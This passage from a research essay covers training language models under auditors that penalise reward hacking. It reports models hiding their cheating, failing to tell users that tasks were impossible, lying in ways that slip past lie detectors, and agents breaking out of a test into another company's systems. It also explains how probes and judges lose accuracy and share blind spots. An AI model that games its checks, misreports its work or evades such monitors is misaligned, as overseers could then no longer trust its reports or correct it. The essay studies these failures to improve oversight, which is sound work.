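Developers have reason to try such rewards, since current models often cheat on impossible tasks without saying so. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes with impossible coding tasks. Across three models, only 72 of 264 cheating episodes included a clear explanation of the problem to the user. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now expanding its training graders to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks. The company announced this after an incident in July 2026 in which its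 agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. That test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

### The test with a withheld auditor

Hochberg proposes running a withheld auditor on the same episodes to tell whether the learner is cheating less or concealing it better. This goes further than giving the auditor its own data, because that auditor still sets the learner's penalty. It also goes further than training a fresh classifier that then helps choose which version to keep.

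Suppose the two auditors detect overt cheating equally often and never flag honest behaviour, but the withheld one detects concealed cheating with a higher probability, d′_K. If κ is the share of episodes with concealed cheating, the difference between the shares that they flag is

(d′_K − d_K) · κ.

In the example above, κ is 0.3 after the penalty. If the withheld auditor catches 60% of concealed cheating, it flags 18% of episodes, compared with 9% for the training auditor. If the penalty had removed all cheating, both would flag nothing. An audit of about 124 episodes has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 18% and 9% at the usual 5% significance level. If only 3% of episodes contained concealed cheating, the audit would need about 1,240 episodes.

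The test can miss cheating altogether. If the behaviour that escapes the training auditor also escapes the withheld one, d′_K equals d_K however much cheating remains. The test can also miss cheating by a learner that recognises when it is being audited and behaves well only then. The withheld auditor should therefore rely on different evidence from the training auditor, such as the results of hidden tests if the training auditor reads code.

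False alarms are also possible. If the withheld auditor flags 5% of honest episodes and the training auditor flags 1%, their flag rates differ by 4 points when the learner never cheats. A developer who didn't know these error rates would infer concealed cheating in 13% of episodes. Even a real difference doesn't prove that the penalty caused the concealment, since the learner may have cheated that way before the penalty began.

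If developers also use the withheld auditor to choose between versions, it becomes less reliable with repeated use, as held-out data do. If 20 versions all cheat and each has a 10% chance of passing the audit, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Some developers keep part of their monitoring out of training for this reason. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, citing the risk of selecting for concealment.

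### Random and systematic errors

As with the warehouse robot's collision sensor, random misses do less harm than a blind spot, even if the auditor's overall accuracy is lower. Suppose an auditor catches every case of 19 equally common kinds of cheating and no case of a twentieth. It scores 95% in a test, but a learner that switches to the twentieth kind keeps the whole reward. An auditor that misses 30% of all cheating at random takes away 70% of the expected reward however the learner cheats. d_O then equals d_K, so the learner can't come out ahead by concealing its cheating.

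Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They built three training environments in which the model learns to cheat without any prompting. It can bypass the tests in coding tasks, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in medical conversations, or invent facts in biographies. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

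In the coding environment, the researchers penalised the model whenever an auditor detected cheating. One auditor was an activation probe, and another was a larger language model acting as judge. Most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers then simulated auditors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than the probe and the judge, even though the real auditors had been at least as accurate before training.

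The rewards explain much of this. With the 90% auditor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average no matter how the learner cheated, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. However, simulating such an auditor requires the true labels, which a developer normally lacks. Adding random noise to a real auditor would not help, because the auditor's blind spots would remain.

Four judges performed similarly in a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

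In three runs of the experiment, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges, which the learner had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This kind of failure is the greatest threat to a withheld auditor, because a different model is not necessarily an independent auditor. Wong and colleagues note that all the judges may just have been too weak or poorly instructed.

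Shared blind spots also limit what developers can gain by combining auditors. In the payoff example, the auditors together must catch more than 85% of concealed cheating. If each catches 30% and their errors are independent, five auditors catch 83% and six catch 88%, so six are enough. But if 20% of concealed cheating is invisible to all of them, no number of auditors can catch more than 80%.

Two further results from the coding environment fit the payoff model. Without any auditor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in cheating, but only six of ten did on easier problems, where honest attempts succeed more often. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also led to more evasion of the probe. Under the heaviest penalties that scaled with the auditor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost nothing but wrong answers.

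Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two environments, using easier problems, more sensitive auditors and stronger judges. For the probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In the medical conversations, the improved judge lowered the rate of agreeing with mistaken patients by 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe did almost as well. In the biographies, the judge lowered the cheating rate by 86 points, but the probe lowered it by only 9. The comparison with random errors covers only the coding environment.

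### Penalties in 266 training runs

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. That study rewarded two language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, for writing programs that pass a visible test, and penalised them according to a probe for deception. The runs covered three penalty strengths and five strengths of the drift penalty. Other tests were hidden from the models, so the gap between the share of programs that pass the visible test and the share that pass all the tests is a measure that doesn't depend on the probe. Ordinary bugs can also cause a gap.

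A low probe score was a poor sign of good behaviour. Of the 119 runs with an average score of at most 0.1, 75 had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Hochberg added a second check, which ran the same programs through the original model and applied the probe there. This ruled out 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of those with large gaps. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps above 10 points, and 19 had gaps above 30.

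The probe-score cutoff of 0.1 was arbitrary and excluded good runs. All 54 runs with the strongest drift penalty had gaps below 10 points, but 36 of them had probe scores above 0.1, so a developer who chose runs by probe score alone would have discarded those 36.

In these runs, large gaps became rarer as the penalty grew, even though stronger penalties might seem likely to produce more concealed failures. The table also includes 29 runs without a penalty, which are not among the 266.

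| Penalty strength | Runs | Gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

This counts against the view that penalties only teach learners to hide their cheating. It is consistent with the payoff model, in which a penalty can restore honest work on some tasks and a large enough one can make concealed cheating unprofitable. But it doesn't confirm the model, because nobody measured the detection rates, the costs or the learner's beliefs about which tasks it could solve. The penalties also applied from the start of training, whereas the model describes a penalty that developers add after discovering a problem. And a small gap isn't always a good sign, because programs that fail every test have no gap.

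The drift penalty separated good runs from bad ones more sharply. Among the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 of the 40 with a weak drift penalty had gaps above 10 points, while none of the 27 with a stronger penalty did.

Penalties on a model's visible reasoning have produced a clearer case of concealment. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that after prolonged training with such penalties, a model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

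### Lie detectors that label training data

An auditor can also act earlier, when developers label the examples that a reward model learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts facts in the prompt. They simulated inexpensive labellers who prefer the deceptive answer unless a lie detector flags it, in which case a more careful reviewer rejects it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The labels followed these scores with some randomness, so they favoured an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time.

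The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to classify the trained model's answers as deceptive or not, and its classifications matched human judgments 91% of the time. Three factors affected whether the model tended towards honesty or evasion.

The detector's hit rate, the share of lies it catches, had the most abrupt effect. When the detector caught 95% of lies in the labelling data, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The change came at a hit rate of about 70% to 75%.

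The learner must have done more than lie at random. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is more than the truth's score of 1 only if t is below one third. At t = 57%, an average lie scores 0.29, so training should have favoured honesty over random lying. Instead, it favoured lies that the detector missed, as the condition d_O − d_K > c describes.

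The amount of exploration also mattered. Unlike reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so training is less likely to turn up deceptive answers that the detector misses. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

The drift penalty was decisive when the detector was mediocre. At a hit rate of about 70%, a weak drift penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought deception close to zero. At a hit rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The starting model had already learned to be honest, so staying close to it favoured honesty. If the starting model were dishonest, the same penalty would make honesty harder to learn.

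*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of answers that deceived without triggering the detector fell from 34% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and there were few runs of the largest model.

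This result could have been different, because a larger reward model can also learn more precisely which lies the labellers reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues found this effect at hit rates of 80% and below, but larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which offset it. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the starting model's own deceptiveness did not differ significantly in their influence.

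They also tested a cheaper procedure that rejects every flagged answer without asking a careful reviewer. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, 10% to 20% of the answers were undetected lies, about the same as with the reviewer. All these experiments used simulated labellers and always compared a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which makes the task simpler than ordinary labelling.

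The main practical difficulty was false alarms, which a careful reviewer would have to check unnecessarily. When the detector was trained on data similar to the data it had to label, it caught 90% of lies while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters. When the researchers trained it on a different dataset, it had to flag more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models to catch the same share of lies.
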